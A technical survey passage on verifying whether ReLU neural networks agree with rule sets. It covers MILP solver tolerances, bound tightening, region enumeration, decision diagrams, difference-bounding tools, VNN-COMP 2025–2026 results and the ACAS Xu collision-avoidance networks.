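Most MILP solvers calculate in floating point and accept small violations of the constraints. By default, Gurobi lets an inequality be violated by up to 10^−6 and a binary variable differ from a whole number by up to 10^−5, according to its *Tolerances and User-Scaling*. A margin at a threshold therefore has no effect unless it is larger than 10^−6. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Formulations*, which documents a package for putting trained models into a MILP, gives this warning for decision trees. The package's default margin is 0, so the solver can take either branch when an input is exactly at a threshold. Thresholds smaller than 10^−6 can also fail, because their difference from 0 is within the tolerance.

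Loose bounds make the tolerances more dangerous. Suppose the solver accepts a = 0.0000099999 as 0. If l = −1,000,000 and u = 1,000,000, the constraint h ≤ u·a then allows an output of 9.999 from a unit that should be off. If u is 1, the same error allows an output of at most 0.00001.

Running the network and the rules on the reported input exposes a false disagreement, but a solver that misses a real disagreement returns no input to check. Gurobi demonstrates how such a miss could arise, using a linear program whose unknowns a script randomly rescales by factors of up to 10^8. Rescaling does not change whether a solution exists, but the solver found the optimum of the original program and reported the rescaled one as "infeasible or unbounded". In a search for counterexamples, a wrong report of "infeasible" would be taken as proof that the network and the rules agree. Stricter tolerances do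 not reliably prevent errors either. Gurobi's support pages describe how, with a tolerance of 10^−9, the solver can treat a binary variable that is almost 1 as 0 and fix it at the wrong value.

Jia and Rinard, whose attacks on verifiers exploited rounding errors, suggested exact MILP solvers with rational inputs as a possible remedy. The open-source solver SCIP has offered such a mode since November 2025. It uses exact fractions where necessary and elsewhere rounds floating-point results in the safe direction (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*). It can also write a certificate of its search for an independent checker, though the certificate doesn't cover the simplifications SCIP makes before the search.

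On a standard collection of MILPs, the exact mode was about ten times slower than the default mode on average, and it solved 161 runs within the two-hour limit, compared with 342 for the default mode. Part of this gap comes from features that the exact mode lacks, since a floating-point version without them solved only 235 runs. The collection consists of general optimisation problems, so the ratio may be different for neural networks. Even an exact result applies to the network over the real numbers, not to the rounded program that runs on a computer.

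### Tightening the bounds

Before the search, the solver needs numerical values for every l and u. The fastest method is interval arithmetic, which finds the worst case for each term separately and adds them up. For the small network, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2) each lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2 for their sum. Maximising the sum over the linear relaxation gives 1.5, and maximising it with the binary variable kept gives the true maximum, 1.

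Suppose another layer contains the unit ReLU(N − 1.6). Interval arithmetic cannot show that it is always off, because 2 − 1.6 is positive, but the relaxation can. Only the full MILP can show that ReLU(N − 1.2) is always off. Each better bound requires solving a separate optimisation problem, and a unit may need two, one for l and one for u.

Tjeng and colleagues reduced this cost by starting with interval arithmetic and using linear programs only for units that it left unstable. Once a method has shown that a unit is always on or always off, better bounds for that unit would not improve the encoding. They tested whether small changes to images of handwritten digits could alter a network's label. For a network with 4,804 ReLU units, a check took 3.5 seconds on average. Computing bounds took 3.4 of these, and the search itself took only 0.08. They then removed one improvement at a time:

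- Using linear programs for every unit from the start doubled the total to 7.8 seconds.
- Computing the bounds for all possible images, instead of only those close to the image in question, raised it to 58 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the search.
- Replacing l and u by −M and M, where M is the larger of the two in size, raised it to 4,598 seconds.

The second of these results suggests that, for a decision tree, it pays to recompute the bounds at each leaf.

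The total number of units does not predict the running time well. Another network with the same 4,804 units, trained differently, took 136 seconds per check and had an average of 546 unstable units, compared with 121 in the first. The method also handled a network with 107,496 units, reaching its 20-minute time limit on only 0.31 percent of the images. But every check covered a tiny box around one image, and a rule usually covers a much larger part of the domain, where many more units are unstable.

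Later methods compromise between interval arithmetic and solving the full MILP. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) moves through the network layer by layer, solving small MILPs on parts of it where faster methods give bounds that are too loose. *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (Sosnin and Tsay, 2024) studies controllers over several time steps, where tight bounds are especially important because any slack at one step carries over to the next.

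### Experiments on equivalence

*Verifying Equivalence Properties of Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Functions* (Kleine Büning, Kern and Sinz, 2020) uses MILP to compare pairs of networks. It considers exact equality, equality within a tolerance and equal labels, and introduces top-k equivalence, which requires the first network's label to be among the k largest outputs of the second. For k = 1 this amounts to equal labels, apart from ties. With a rule set in place of the first network, top-2 equivalence would allow the rule set's label to rank second among the network's outputs.

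Their original network classified 8 × 8 pixel images of digits and had two hidden layers, with 32 and 16 units. They compared it with pruned copies, in which 10 to 90 percent of the weights were 0, and with smaller networks of 30 or 36 hidden units trained to imitate it. They ran the Gurobi solver on a laptop.

Over the whole domain, Gurobi found a counterexample for every pair within a minute. The paper shows one that doesn't look like a digit at all. It considers such inputs irrelevant in practice, so it examines regions around the centres of five dense clusters of training images to find how far from each centre the networks still agree.

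To find the largest radius within which the two models agree, Kleine Büning and colleagues minimised the distance from the centre to a counterexample. Maximising the radius directly would fail because the solver could choose the centre as the input, where the models agree, and return any radius. A counterexample had to violate equivalence by at least a small threshold, so the minimum distance doesn't quite prove that the models agree at all smaller distances. Proving that takes a second check with a fixed radius.

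Checking for equal labels took between one and 30 minutes. For top-2 equivalence, the solver reached the three-hour limit and returned only upper and lower bounds on the distance. The number of integer variables seemed to affect the running time most. Top-2 equivalence needs more of them because the program has to sort the outputs, and each further place in the ranking adds ten binary variables. Smaller and sparser networks were usually faster to check, and so were smaller regions, which allow tighter bounds.

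These networks are very small, with fewer than 100 hidden units per pair. A year later, *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* concluded that the MILP method lacks scalability, and reported that a different method was faster on four of five benchmarks that allowed a tolerance. Newer tools exploit similarities between the networks. Teuber and colleagues bound the difference between two networks layer by layer, and on pruned networks from particle physics their tool was typically more than 300 times faster than a leading general-purpose verifier. But this approach helps check whether outputs agree within a tolerance, not whether labels are equal, and a rule set has no layers to match with the network's.

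### Trees and forests in the same program

The same solvers can handle decision trees. Gurobi's package gives each leaf a binary variable, requires these variables to add up to 1, and imposes a leaf's conditions only if its variable is 1. A user can put a network and a tree into one program with shared inputs and maximise the difference between their outputs. The package also covers random forests and boosted trees, whose outputs are weighted sums over many trees. Gurobi warns, however, that just generating the program for a large forest can take a long time.

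The encoding of the tree has a relaxation gap of its own. Biggs and Perakis (2023), in *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees*, show that, with earlier encodings, the relaxation can have fractional corner points even for a single tree. They propose one that avoids this. When every leaf is a box, one can achieve it by requiring each input x_i to satisfy

sum of (lower end of leaf k) · q_k ≤ x_i ≤ sum of (upper end of leaf k) · q_k,

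where q_k is the binary of leaf k and the ends are those of its range for x_i. Take a tree that divides the range from 0 to 1 into three equal leaves, and suppose the relaxation gives the first two leaves weight 0.5 each. These inequalities then limit x to 0.5, whereas a standard big-M encoding allows x up to 2/3. For a forest, or for a tree combined with a network, the relaxation can still have fractional corners, so the solver still has to branch.

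For a single tree, it is often simpler to solve one MILP per leaf, which removes the leaf binaries and gives the network's units tighter bounds. This also works for a rule list in which each rule tests one feature, because such a list is a one-sided tree with one leaf per rule, counting the final default as a rule, as *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) notes. The approach does not scale to forests, because the number of leaf combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

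### MILP or SMT

A MILP solver that runs out of time can still give bounds on the largest gap, for example that it lies between 0.2 and 0.7, which may be enough to settle a claim about tolerances. Z3 gave no estimate of the largest gap when it timed out on the lane-keeping networks.

Tjeng and colleagues report that their MILP method was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest input change that alters a label. They took the Reluplex times from another paper, so the ratio is only approximate. Reluplex is also no longer the fastest SMT-based tool.

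SMT solvers are better suited to rules with a complicated logical structure. In a MILP, a nested "or" requires more binary variables and more large constants, which tend to weaken the relaxation. General-purpose SMT solvers avoid this. Their exact arithmetic also handles strict inequalities, so they can decide agreement right at a threshold. One can therefore use a MILP with margins for most of the domain and an exact SMT solver for the strips around the thresholds.

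## Converting the network into regions, trees or decision diagrams

SMT and MILP solvers look for a disagreement without writing out the function the network computes. One can instead write the function out first, as a list of regions, a tree or a decision diagram, and then compare it with the rules piece by piece.

### Cutting the domain into regions

The most direct conversion passes a whole set of inputs through the network. For the small network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2), this set starts as the unit square. The first unit's weighted sum, x1 − x2, can be positive or negative on the square, so the algorithm cuts the square along the diagonal. The unit outputs x1 − x2 on the lower triangle, where x1 ≥ x2, and 0 on the upper triangle. The second unit's weighted sum, x2, is never negative, so it needs no cut. The network therefore outputs x1 on the lower triangle and x2 on the upper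 triangle.

The rules then cut these pieces further. The faulty rule, which outputs x1 if x1 ≥ x2 + 0.1 and x2 otherwise, divides the lower triangle into a smaller triangle and a band. Both models output x1 in the smaller triangle and x2 in the upper triangle. In the band the network outputs x1 and the rule outputs x2, and solving a linear program shows that the gap gets arbitrarily close to 0.1. Three comparisons, one per piece, are enough to decide whether the models agree and to locate the rule's error.

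*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* applies this method to pairs of networks. Its tool, NNEquiv, stores each piece as a list of linear constraints on the inputs and a linear formula for the current value of every unit. A layer's weighted sums change only the formulas, and a cut adds one constraint. After a piece passes through the first network, NNEquiv sends the same inputs through the second, which may cut the piece again. On each final piece, both networks' outputs are linear formulas in the same inputs, so linear programs can find the largest gap between them. With a rule set in place of the second network, the second pass would only cut the pieces along the rules' conditions.

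Cuts that almost coincide leave very thin pieces, which can cause numerical errors. A linear programming solver returned widely different maxima for one such problem, depending on what it had solved before. NNEquiv therefore uses an exact solver to confirm that a piece is empty before discarding it. The same precaution makes sense for extracted rules, because their thresholds may lie very close to the points where the network's units switch.

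Cutting at every unstable unit is often unnecessary. NNEquiv first replaces such a unit with a range of possible outputs, and cuts only if the resulting bounds are too loose to prove agreement. This and two smaller improvements reduced the total time for nine benchmarks from 54,390 seconds to 1,553. However, the ranges make some stable later units look unstable, which leads to useless cuts. A simulated version that knew in advance how far to cut each piece took 635 seconds.

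The table compares NNEquiv with the MILP method of Kleine Büning and colleagues on these benchmarks. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and the digit classifiers have 64.

| Networks | Kind of agreement | NNEquiv | MILP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 1 and retrained copy | gap below 0.05 | 167 s | over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu 1 and smaller imitation | gap below 0.05 | 85 s | over 3 hours |
| ACAS Xu 2 and retrained copy | gap below 0.05 | 327 s | over 3 hours |
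| ACAS Xu 2 and smaller imitation | gap below 0.05 | 109 s | 320 s |
| Digits, large | gap below 15 | 36 s | 20 s |
| Digits, small | equal labels | 14 s | 4 s |
| Digits, medium | equal labels | 95 s | 4 s |
| Digits, large | equal labels | 13 s | 26 s |
| Digits, larger | equal labels | 707 s | 386 s |

Enumeration did best on the networks with few inputs. For each pair, the experimenters checked only one region of the domain, chosen to be hard for the version of NNEquiv that cuts at every unstable unit, so the times do not indicate how long a full comparison would take.

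Within two minutes per region, NNEquiv also found a counterexample in 890 of 900 regions, while the MILP method found one in 305. But random sampling had already found a disagreement at the centre of every region, so the test doesn't show that enumeration finds anything that sampling would miss.

### Millions of regions

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer program that better shows how many regions an algorithm can now list. The researchers needed every linear region of a ReLU network within a bounded domain to prove that control systems return to a resting state.

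Hyperlyve starts in one region of the first hidden layer and steps across each of its walls into the neighbouring regions, until it finds no new ones. It then does the same for the second layer inside each first-layer region, and so on through the layers. Regions inside different first-layer regions never overlap, so different processors can work on them without sharing a list of visited regions.

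These are some of the results on a 64-core machine:

| Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 236 | 4.6 s |
| 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 78 s |
| 5 (ACAS Xu) | 300 | 39,835 | 8 s |
| 8 | 128 | 734 | 4.6 s |
| 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940 s |

The last network has two hidden layers of 256 units. With eight inputs, the worst-case formula allows more than 400 trillion regions for the first layer alone, far more than the network actually has. Network size is a poor guide to the number of regions, and a larger domain can contain more of them.

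Two competing programs failed to finish the networks with 280,217 and 6,370,164 regions within an hour. Yarbrough and colleagues report that Hyperlyve is over 150 times faster than competing tools, but this ratio compares it with the slower of the two programs on the ACAS Xu network. The other program took 350 seconds on that network, about 44 times as long as Hyperlyve. On three small networks, one of the competitors was faster than Hyperlyve.

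To compare such a list with a rule set, one would also have to cut each region along the conditions of the rules that apply in it. The gap between the two models' outputs is linear on each resulting piece, so its largest value occurs at a corner, and one only has to evaluate both models at the corners. Hyperlyve already tests in this way whether a network's output is positive. However, it works in floating point and skips any region too thin to contain a ball of a certain minimum size, so it would miss a disagreement inside such a region.

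### Trees that one can subtract

*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) arranges the regions in a tree called a Typed Affine Decision Structure (TADS). Each inner node tests a linear inequality, each leaf contains a linear formula for the output, and identical subtrees can be merged. To build a TADS, a program runs the network with formulas in place of numbers and branches at every unit that could be either on or off.

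Unlike a ReLU network, a TADS can represent a function that jumps at a threshold. An ordinary decision tree is therefore already a TADS, and one can subtract it from the network's TADS. The subtraction replaces each leaf of one structure with a copy of the other, then subtracts the decision tree's formula from the network's at each new leaf. For N on the unit square and the faulty rule, the result has four paths.

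| x1 ≥ x2? | x1 ≥ x2 + 0.1? | Network minus rule |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 |
| yes | no | x1 − x2 |
| no | yes | no such input |
| no | no | 0 |

A linear program can detect that no input follows the third path. The network and the rule set agree if and only if the difference is 0 on all the other paths. In this example, the difference is nonzero on the second path, which describes every counterexample and the size of the gap. A solver that stops at the first counterexample gives much less information. To allow a tolerance ε, one computes ReLU(D − ε) + ReLU(−D − ε), where D is the difference. This sum is positive exactly where the gap exceeds ε.

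The difference tree can have as many leaves as the product of the two trees' leaf counts. For the 39,835 regions of the ACAS Xu network and a decision tree with 100 leaves, the product is about four million, which is still manageable. But the network's tree can be exponentially large in the number of hidden units. In *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) consider fully converting even medium-sized networks far from feasible, and acknowledge that their method does not yet scale as well as the leading verifiers.

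Nolte and colleagues therefore convert the network only on a chosen part of the domain. This suits rule sets, since one could convert the network separately on the inputs each rule covers. For images, they also reduce the number of inputs with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions in which the data vary most. Checking only these directions can miss counterexamples outside them if the network was trained on full images. Training the network on the reduced inputs instead extends the guarantee to every input it can receive, and the loss of accuracy was small.

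### Decision trees for controllers

If only the labels matter, each leaf can contain a label instead of a formula. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, convert networks that choose among a few actions. They call the result a "soft" decision tree, a term that usually refers to trees that blend several branches, but theirs follows a single path for each input. The algorithm builds the tree from the top, with three rules for each node:

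1. If some unit can be either on or off for the inputs that reach the node, split on that unit.
2. If every unit is settled but more than one label can still win, split on which of two outputs is larger.
3. Otherwise, make the node a leaf with the winning label.

The algorithm uses linear programs to check which cases are possible, so it never creates branches that no input can reach. In the simplest example, the network has one hidden unit, h = ReLU(x), and three outputs, 0.001, 0 and h, the largest of which determines the label. The tree first tests whether x is positive. If it is not, the tree returns label 1. If it is, the tree tests whether x exceeds 0.001, returning label 3 if it does and label 1 otherwise. This tree has three leaves, although the equivalent rule "if x > 0.001, label 3; else label 1" needs only two. An exact conversion therefore may not give the shortest description,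 and trees with different structures can compute the same function.

The tree's size is at most polynomial in the width of the layers if the number of inputs, outputs and layers is fixed. Chang and colleagues converted every controller in their experiments in under a minute. They used two standard control tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill, and CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. The trees grew faster for CartPole, which has four inputs, than for MountainCar, which has two.

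Replacing the network with its tree made verification up to 21 times faster for MountainCar and up to twice as fast for CartPole. These times are for analysing the whole control loop, for example to prove that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from any starting point in a given range, and not for comparing a network with a rule set. The solver has to include the controller again for every step, and the tree's formula is simpler because it has no unknowns for hidden units, so a single conversion can save time repeatedly.

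Converting the network to a tree doesn't make the rest of the problem easy. When the solver had to handle all steps in a single query, it took more than 60,000 seconds on even the controller with one hidden unit beyond 38 steps, and on its three-leaf tree beyond 64 steps.

### Decision diagrams for binarised networks

Binarised networks with yes/no inputs are the simplest to compare with a rule set, because one can convert them into ordered binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram tests the inputs in a fixed order and merges all branches that lead to the same behaviour. Each function has exactly one fully merged diagram for a given order, so the network and the rule set agree on all inputs exactly when their diagrams for that order are identical.

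A TADS has no such standard form. Its tests are inequalities over real numbers, and one test can imply another. For example, x1 ≥ x2 + 0.1 implies x1 ≥ x2. Schlüter and colleagues also expect that putting the tests in a fixed order would typically make the size of the TADS doubly exponential in the number of units.

A single unit of a binarised network is easy to convert. If its weights are all 1 or −1, it is on when enough of its inputs match the signs of their weights, which makes it an M-of-N rule. The diagram reads the inputs one by one and only has to keep track of how many have matched so far. For a unit that needs 10 matches out of 20, the diagram contains only 110 tests, far fewer than the number of ordinary rules needed to express the unit. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds its diagrams from counting conditions of this kind. For larger whole-number weights, the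 diagram has to keep track of a running sum. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) uses an algorithm for single units whose running time depends on the size of the weights, not just on their number of digits.

Combining the units into a network takes the most computation, because each step can multiply the sizes of the diagrams. Shi and colleagues nevertheless obtained compact diagrams for networks that classify handwritten digits. They used a more general kind of diagram that does not have to test the inputs one after another.

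If the two diagrams differ, an algorithm can combine them into a third that outputs 1 wherever the network and the rule set disagree, and then count the inputs that lead to 1. This gives the exact share of all possible inputs on which they disagree. But for images, nearly all possible inputs look like random noise, so this share may be a poor estimate of how often they disagree on images that occur in practice.

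### Why the cost moves into the conversion

Once the network has been converted to a tree or a decision diagram, comparing it with a rule set in the same form takes time polynomial in the size of both. If the conversion also always took polynomial time, one could decide agreement in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. So unless P = NP, the conversion takes more than polynomial time for some networks.

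Often it is slow because the converted form is huge. Take the function

(a1 and b1) or (a2 and b2) or … or (a20 and b20).

One example is the function of 20 pairs of binary inputs, (a1, b1) to (a20, b20), that is true when both inputs in at least one pair are true. A binarised network can compute it with one unit per pair and one more to combine them. A decision diagram that tests the inputs pair by pair, in the order a1, b1, a2, b2 and so on, has 42 nodes. One that tests all the a's before the b's has 2,097,152 nodes, because its paths must separate every combination of a's. A good order keeps the diagram small here, but some functions have no small diagram in any order.

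The conversion can also be slow when its result is small. If a network evaluates an unsatisfiable formula, its decision diagram is a single leaf with output 0. But to produce that leaf, the algorithm has to establish that the formula is unsatisfiable, and the intermediate diagrams may be enormous.

Converting the network is therefore useful mainly when one network must be compared with many rule sets. For example, an extraction algorithm that keeps revising its rules can reuse the converted network each time. For a single comparison, a solver can often stop early, at the first counterexample or once its bounds are tight enough.

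### Following the difference between two networks

When both models are networks with almost the same weights, such as a network before and after pruning, bounding their difference directly can avoid much of this work. VeryDiff, a tool Teuber and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this layer by layer.

Suppose a copy of N has ReLU(1.01·x1 − x2) as its first unit. On the unit square, this unit's output lies between 0 and 1.01, and the original's lies between 0 and 1. From these ranges alone, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1.01. But the two weighted sums differ by only 0.01·x1, and ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.01. In the next layer, let h and h′ be the outputs of the original unit and its copy, and let w and w′ be the weights they are multiplied by. Then

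w′h′ − wh = w′(h′ − h) + (w′ − w)h.

The first term is small if the difference so far is small, and the second is small if the weights are nearly equal. VeryDiff bounds the outputs of both networks as well as their difference. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the input region in half and tries again. It never splits on units, so it isn't guaranteed to reach an answer, but it did better than complete solvers at proving agreement.

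On pairs of ACAS Xu networks, VeryDiff proved agreement within a tolerance in 150 cases, compared with 121 for the general-purpose verifier α,β-CROWN, 110 for Marabou and 37 for NNEquiv. On pruned digit classifiers, VeryDiff proved 352 cases and α,β-CROWN 175, but α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples (110 against 62). When Teuber and colleagues turned off the bounds on the difference between the two networks, VeryDiff proved only about a fifteenth as many cases on the digit classifiers.

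When VeryDiff checked whether two networks give equal labels, the bounds on the difference between the networks slowed it down. If label 1 wins by a tiny margin in the first network, a small difference can make label 2 win in the second. Teuber and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, that the labels match wherever the first network is confident. They measure confidence by the softmax value, which turns the outputs into positive shares that add up to 1. A confidence of at least 0.9 implies that the winning output exceeds every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The second network must then give the same label if none of these margins changes by that much between the networks.

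On the pruned networks from particle physics, VeryDiff proved this kind of agreement in 77 cases and α,β-CROWN in 18. The median speedup of more than 300 reported earlier was calculated over the cases that both tools solved. For some networks, however, the proof only covered inputs with a confidence of at least 0.9999999, so the guarantee is very limited.

The requirement also makes sense for a rule set, which would have to match the network's label only where the network is confident. But bounding the difference layer by layer helps much less, because a rule set has no layers. One can rewrite the rules as a ReLU network, but its units will not usually correspond to those of the trained network. The correct rule for N, for example, could become

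ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(x1),

which also outputs the larger of the two inputs on the unit square. Comparing it with N unit by unit, using simple ranges, shows only that the first units differ by at most 1 and so do the second units. The outputs could then differ by up to 2, although they are in fact equal. Bounding the two outputs separately gives the same result, so nothing is gained.

In experiments, ReluDiff, an earlier tool of this type, lost the advantage when the weights differed more, even though the networks had the same layers. According to *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, ReluDiff quickly proved agreement for ACAS Xu networks whose weights differed by about 0.00009 on average because they were stored with fewer digits. For retrained copies, whose weights differed by about 0.48, it was slower than NNEquiv at tolerances of 5 and below, and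 it timed out at small tolerances.

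## Where exact checks stop scaling

Complete solvers have proved properties of a network with 138 million parameters but failed to settle many questions about networks with fewer than 80,000. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to whether a solver will finish. Running time depends much more on how many units are unstable over the domain, how many inputs the network has, how deep it is, and how close its output comes to breaking the rule.

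### Unstable units in a small ball and in the whole domain

Only unstable units force a solver to approximate or to split. If such a unit's weighted sum lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the usual straight upper bound on its output is too high by as much as

u·|l| / (u − l).

Most published successes concern local robustness, meaning that a network's label stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of one given input. Researchers call this set a ball, although it is usually a box. Suppose a network has 100 inputs between 0 and 1, and each first-layer unit has weights of 0.1 or −0.1. If every input may change by 1/255, one brightness step in a digital image, a unit's weighted sum can change by at most about 0.04. A unit is unstable only if its weighted sum at the given input is within 0.04 of 0. For random inputs, with weighted sums centred on 0, about 11 percent of the units are this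 close.

Over the whole cube of inputs, the same weighted sums range from −5 to 5, so every one of these units is unstable. The approximation is also less accurate, with a largest error of 2.5 for this range, compared with 0.02 for a range of −0.04 to 0.04. With 1,000 units in the layer, the solver has to handle about 110 unstable units with small approximation errors in the ball, and 1,000 with large errors in the cube.

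Combining local proofs cannot cover the whole domain either. Each ball in this example is 2/255 wide in every direction, so covering the cube would take more than 10^210 balls.

Training also affects the number of unstable units, as it did in the two digit classifiers of equal size that Tjeng and colleagues compared. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example. Researchers trained image classifiers of one architecture to be robust to changes of 2/255 or 8/255, then ran a solver on 10,000 images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The solver timed out on 658 images for the smaller change and 134 for the larger one, even though the larger change allows far more inputs. Presumably, training for larger changes had moved more units away from their switching points. That training also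 lowered accuracy from 84 to 57 percent.

Rewriting a network can also make a property harder to prove, even though the property and the function the network computes stay the same. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's program ReluSplitter does this by making some of the network's stable units unstable.

### Inputs, depth and boundaries

If a network has few inputs, a solver can split the input space into smaller and smaller boxes until the bounds on the network's output are tight enough in each one. Halving each of five input ranges four times gives 2^20 boxes, or about a million. Halving each of 100 ranges just once gives about 10^30. The time to compute bounds for each box grows moderately with the number of parameters, so a very large network with two inputs can be easier to check than a small one with 100.

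Depth makes bounds looser. Suppose the later layers of the example network also have 100 units each and weights of 0.1 or −0.1. Interval arithmetic then gives a range of ±0.04 in the first layer, ±0.4 in the second and ±4 in the third, so by the third layer the bounds for the small ball are almost as loose as those for the whole cube. Better methods account for all units depending on the same inputs, but their bounds loosen too. Yarbrough and colleagues give this as the reason for checking a control system region by region. The combined bounds on the network and the system it controls loosen so quickly over the entire domain that a solver has to split very often.

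The difficulty also depends on how precise the bounds must be to prove the claim. If the gap between the network and the rule set never exceeds 0.1 and the tolerance is 1, a bound that is 0.8 too high still proves agreement. Claims about labels have no such margin near a boundary, where the network's output crosses the threshold, so any error in the bounds leaves a strip around the boundary undecided. If a solver uses boxes 0.01 wide, a flat boundary across the unit cube passes through about 100 boxes with two inputs and about 100 million with five.

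Splitting on units can decide exactly whether the network and the rules agree near a threshold, but a trained network's boundary rarely coincides with the rule's, so the check usually finds a counterexample there. Someone who wants a proof of agreement has to allow a tolerance or exclude a strip of inputs around each threshold.

### How α,β-CROWN computes its bounds

The solver α,β-CROWN combines branch and bound with linear bounds that a graphics processor can compute for many subproblems at once. The small network N(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) shows how. On the unit square the second unit is always on, so N = h + x2, where h is the output of the unstable first unit. For any number α between 0 and 1, h is at least α(x1 − x2). To prove that N is never less than x1, the solver can use

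N − x1 ≥ α(x1 − x2) + x2 − x1 = (α − 1)(x1 − x2).

The right-hand side can be as low as −1 when α = 0, but it is 0 everywhere when α = 1, which proves the claim without a split. α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α for all unstable units by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method similar to the one used in training.

If no choice of α is good enough, the solver splits. Take the branch where the first unit is off. There N = x2, so the claim becomes x2 − x1 ≥ 0, which is false on the square as a whole but true in this branch, because the unit is off only if x1 − x2 ≤ 0. The solver brings in this condition with a second number, β ≥ 0:

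x2 − x1 ≥ (x2 − x1) + β(x1 − x2) = (β − 1)(x1 − x2).

With β = 1, the bound is again 0. This takes a few multiplications instead of a linear program.

For networks with few inputs, α,β-CROWN can split the input ranges instead of the units. The 2025 version also discards the parts of a subproblem that its bounds have already settled. Its developers report that this more than halved the running time on some stability proofs for controllers (quoted in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

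### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The Verification of Neural Networks Competition has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the solvers on cloud computers of equal cost. A solver gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample within the time limit and loses 150 for each wrong answer.

α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. In 2026, 13 solvers took part, and the main track had 3,373 queries. α,β-CROWN solved 94 percent of them, Vibecheck 92 percent, PyRAT 79 percent and NeuralSAT 78 percent. Vibecheck is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it received no penalties for wrong answers.

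The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on nine of the benchmarks from 2026. Some of the time limits are averages.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What one query covers | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | local | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | local | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | local | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
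| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | part of the domain | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | region of one linear rule | 15 min | 60 of 60 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | a ring around the target state | 30 s | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | whole domain | 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | whole domain | 10 min | 32 of 32 |
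| Encoded 3-SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | whole domain | 100 s | 100 of 100 |

The number of parameters predicts little here. The drone network is the smallest trained network in the table, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its properties. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters, and five solvers answered every query about them, helped by the networks having only two inputs. Each query only compares the output with a single random number.

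The taxiing controller, which steers an aircraft along a taxiway, comes closest to a comparison with a rule set. Researchers had approximated it with a list of linear formulas, each valid in its own region. In each query, the solver checks whether the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula for one region. It proved 59 of these claims and refuted one. Each proof shows that the network agrees with a single rule within the margin. To prove this for the whole domain, the regions would have to cover every possible state.

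The 3-SAT networks resemble those in the hardness proofs. Four solvers decided all 100 of them, half satisfiable and half not, so worst-case hardness did not prevent exact checks at this size. Ordinary SAT solvers also solve random formulas with 100 variables easily.

One entrant, SuperSimple, shows how much depends on splitting. Its developer left splitting out on purpose, so it only searches for counterexamples and computes bounds once. On a set of local queries about image classifiers, it found 21 of the 25 proofs that the best solvers found. For ACAS Xu it found 54 of 139, and for the safety certificates, whose queries cover the whole domain, none of six. (For some other local benchmarks the comparison would be unfair, because the proposers had removed the easy cases.)

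The scores do not prove that every answer is right, because for most queries nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Unless some solver finds a counterexample, the organisers cannot expose a false claim that a property holds. SobolBox samples inputs and searches for extreme outputs, and its developer acknowledges that it cannot prove anything. It still got full marks for the lattice networks and the taxiing controller, but it gave two wrong answers on another benchmark.

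A 2026 change to the competition's query language added the ability to describe properties of several networks at once, which may make the competition more relevant to checking agreement.

### The aircraft-collision networks

ACAS Xu is the best-studied case of neural networks trained to replace a set of rules. The rules came from an optimisation. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian et al., 2016) describes how engineers model an encounter between two aircraft as a sequence of decisions, compute the best advice for each situation and store the results in a table. The table is very large because it takes many numbers to describe an encounter.

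There are 45 networks, one for each combination of values of two quantities. MathWorks' *Explore ACAS Xu Neural Networks* lists nine values for the time until the aircraft are no longer separated in height and five for the previous advice. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its 300 ReLU units form six layers of 50. It scores five pieces of advice ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system follows the one with the lowest score.

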